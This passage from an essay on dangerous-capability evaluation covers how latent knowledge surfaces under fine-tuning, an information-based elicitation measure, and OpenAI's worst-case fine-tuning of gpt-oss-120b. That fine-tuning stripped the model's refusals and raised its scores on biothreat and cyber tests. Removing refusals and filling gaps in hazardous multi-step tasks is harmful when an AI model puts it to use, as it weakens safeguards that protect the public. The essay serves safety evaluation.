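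*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* tested a model on rare biomedical facts. It counted a medical term as half-known if at least one of 50 sampled answers gave the term's correct catalogue number. When fine-tuning included these facts, the model learned the half-known ones after an average of 2.9 passes through the data, compared with 11.4 for the rest. When the model trained on 400 facts from a catalogue of gene functions, it became correct on only 22 of 379 others that it had got wrong, and most of those 22 were among the 40 or so that it had half known.

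Fine-tuning also introduced errors. Of 43 gene-function facts that the model got right at the start, it got 24 wrong at some point during training. An evaluator who tests only the fine-tuned version could therefore miss rare facts that the original model could recall.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to tell whether fine-tuning has brought out an ability or taught it. They point out that a latent skill and an absent one can start with the same score, so they measure how much information the model absorbs on the way to its final score:

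*EDL* = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − *L*)

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on training example *i* just before the model learns from it, and *L* is the finished model's loss on new examples. Suppose the loss falls from 3 bits to 0.5 bits per example. If it drops all at once after five examples, the model has absorbed 12.5 bits. If it falls steadily over 100 examples, the model has absorbed 125 bits, even though the final score is the same.

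*Bits That Count* reports that a few bits from one example can unlock a large part of an existing ability. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the missing performance. A partly stored skill would presumably need an intermediate amount of information, but none of these experiments appears to test such a skill.

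Donoway and colleagues show that this measure, like the average training loss, misses rare knowledge. An evaluator interested in a rare hazard should therefore calculate it on questions about that hazard, not on a broad science test.

A large gain after extensive fine-tuning doesn't prove that the model already had the ability. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) notes that good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it wouldn't have produced by itself. For an open model, though, the risk depends less on where the ability came from than on how much data and computing power it takes to obtain.

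### Worst-case fine-tuning at OpenAI

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in 2025, it fine-tuned the model to test how dangerous an attacker could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed a skilled attacker with specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They trained one version to stop refusing requests, then trained further versions for biology with a web browser and for cybersecurity with a command-line terminal.

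The released model scored zero on free-response questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model scored above the human expert baseline. The fine-tuned model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, on one of the company's biology tests and lower on the others. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the "High" risk level in either field.

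Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the fine-tuned model's improvement in biology to browsing and to the fact that it no longer refused to answer. There is little sign that fine-tuning made faint knowledge clearer.

They also had the model answer each multiple-choice question many times and took the most popular answer, but accuracy didn't improve. Voting should help if noisily stored knowledge gives the right answer a slight lead. For example, if a model picks the right option 40% of the time and each of three wrong ones 20% of the time, the most popular of 100 answers will be right about 99% of the time. The lack of improvement suggests that when the model was wrong, a particular wrong answer was usually its most likely one.

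Wallace and colleagues also checked whether using less biology text had weakened the model. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a model of similar general ability, and the two did about equally well on biology tests. A fact that was just above the storage threshold should fall below it when its frequency is halved. The tests may therefore have mainly covered knowledge well above the threshold and missed any loss of rarer details. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that many harmful capabilities depend more on knowledge of the world than on reasoning, and that training on the documents that were filtered out might have increased the model's ability further.

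More recent evaluations use similar methods. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common ones: prompting a "helpful-only" model, which doesn't refuse, and fine-tuning a model for a particular dangerous task. The first is convenient because the same model works for many tests. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that a helpful-only version was well below the ability needed to run an influence campaign by itself, while the finished model refused. Anthropic used a helpful-only version again for Mythos 5.1. Using a helpful-only model removes refusal as a source of suppression, but it doesn't help the model recall a fact or repair a distorted one.

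OpenAI evaluated GPT-6 Astra with both benchmarks and expert-led testing, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. Experts can notice a nearly correct answer and follow up on it, which a fixed set of questions doesn't allow.

Test results depend heavily on how hard evaluators try to elicit a capability. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capability that leaves out the elicitation method applies only to one test set-up. It cites work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which elicitation changed results on some agent tasks much more than a new model version did. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives a score of 75% to a developer's commitment to match its elicitation to the resources of likely attackers, and asks for details such as how much computing power goes into fine-tuning.

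### Ten steps at 90%

Developers often define dangerous capabilities in terms of complete tasks. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, for example, one route to the company's "Critical" threshold is to plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack given only a high-level goal. Small errors multiply over such a task, as in the earlier example with 20 details. If ten steps are all essential and independent, the chance of completing them is the reliability per step raised to the tenth power:

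| Reliability per step | Chance that all ten succeed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A modest gain in how accurately a network stores facts can look like a sudden new capability. Suppose a task has ten steps, and each requires a different fact with ten possible answers. By the rate-distortion formula for such facts, raising accuracy from 80% to 95% takes less than one extra bit per fact. If errors are independent, this raises the success rate on the whole task from 11% to 60%.

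Learning can produce a similar jump. Donoway and colleagues describe a toy model in which a learner must encounter every component of a task before it can do the whole task. With ten equally common components, 15 random examples cover about eight on average but have only a 5% chance of covering all ten. With 30 examples, the chance is 63%.

Scoring each step of a task separately gives earlier warning than scoring only the whole task. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, every model scored zero on simulated network attacks unless it received hints. A zero for the whole task doesn't show whether the model failed at the first step or the last.

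The independence assumption matters, however. A model that is 90% reliable on average might always get nine steps right and the tenth wrong, and so never finish. One missing arbitrary detail would have this effect, and supplying it would raise the success rate from zero to 100% with no change to the model. If errors instead cluster in the same attempts, the success rate could be as high as 90%.

One reply is that checking, retrieval and reasoning can correct many of these errors. Suppose a model notices 80% of its errors and retries each of those once, again with a 90% chance of success. Reliability per step rises from 90% to 97.2%, and the chance of completing all ten steps rises from 35% to 75%. Gekhman and colleagues offer some support for this reply. In every comparison, they ranked candidate answers better by asking the model whether each was true than by using the model's probability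 of producing it. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovers many facts that models have encoded but can't recall directly.

How much this helps depends on the error. A second attempt doesn't help if the model gives the same wrong number each time, and self-checking may not catch it. In the Volvo example, the model rated "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" equally likely to be correct. Looking up the number works if someone has published it, but OpenAI's protocol tests included procedures from experts' own laboratories that were not online. In cybersecurity, browsing gave OpenAI's fine-tuned model useful information only 4% of the time.

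Testers of newer models still find gaps between steps. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card, reports a consensus that Mythos 5.1 can do most steps in biology but "still leaves narrow gaps". To investigate how much protection such gaps offer, evaluators can give the model harmless stand-in tasks, supply one missing step at a time, and check whether it completes the rest.
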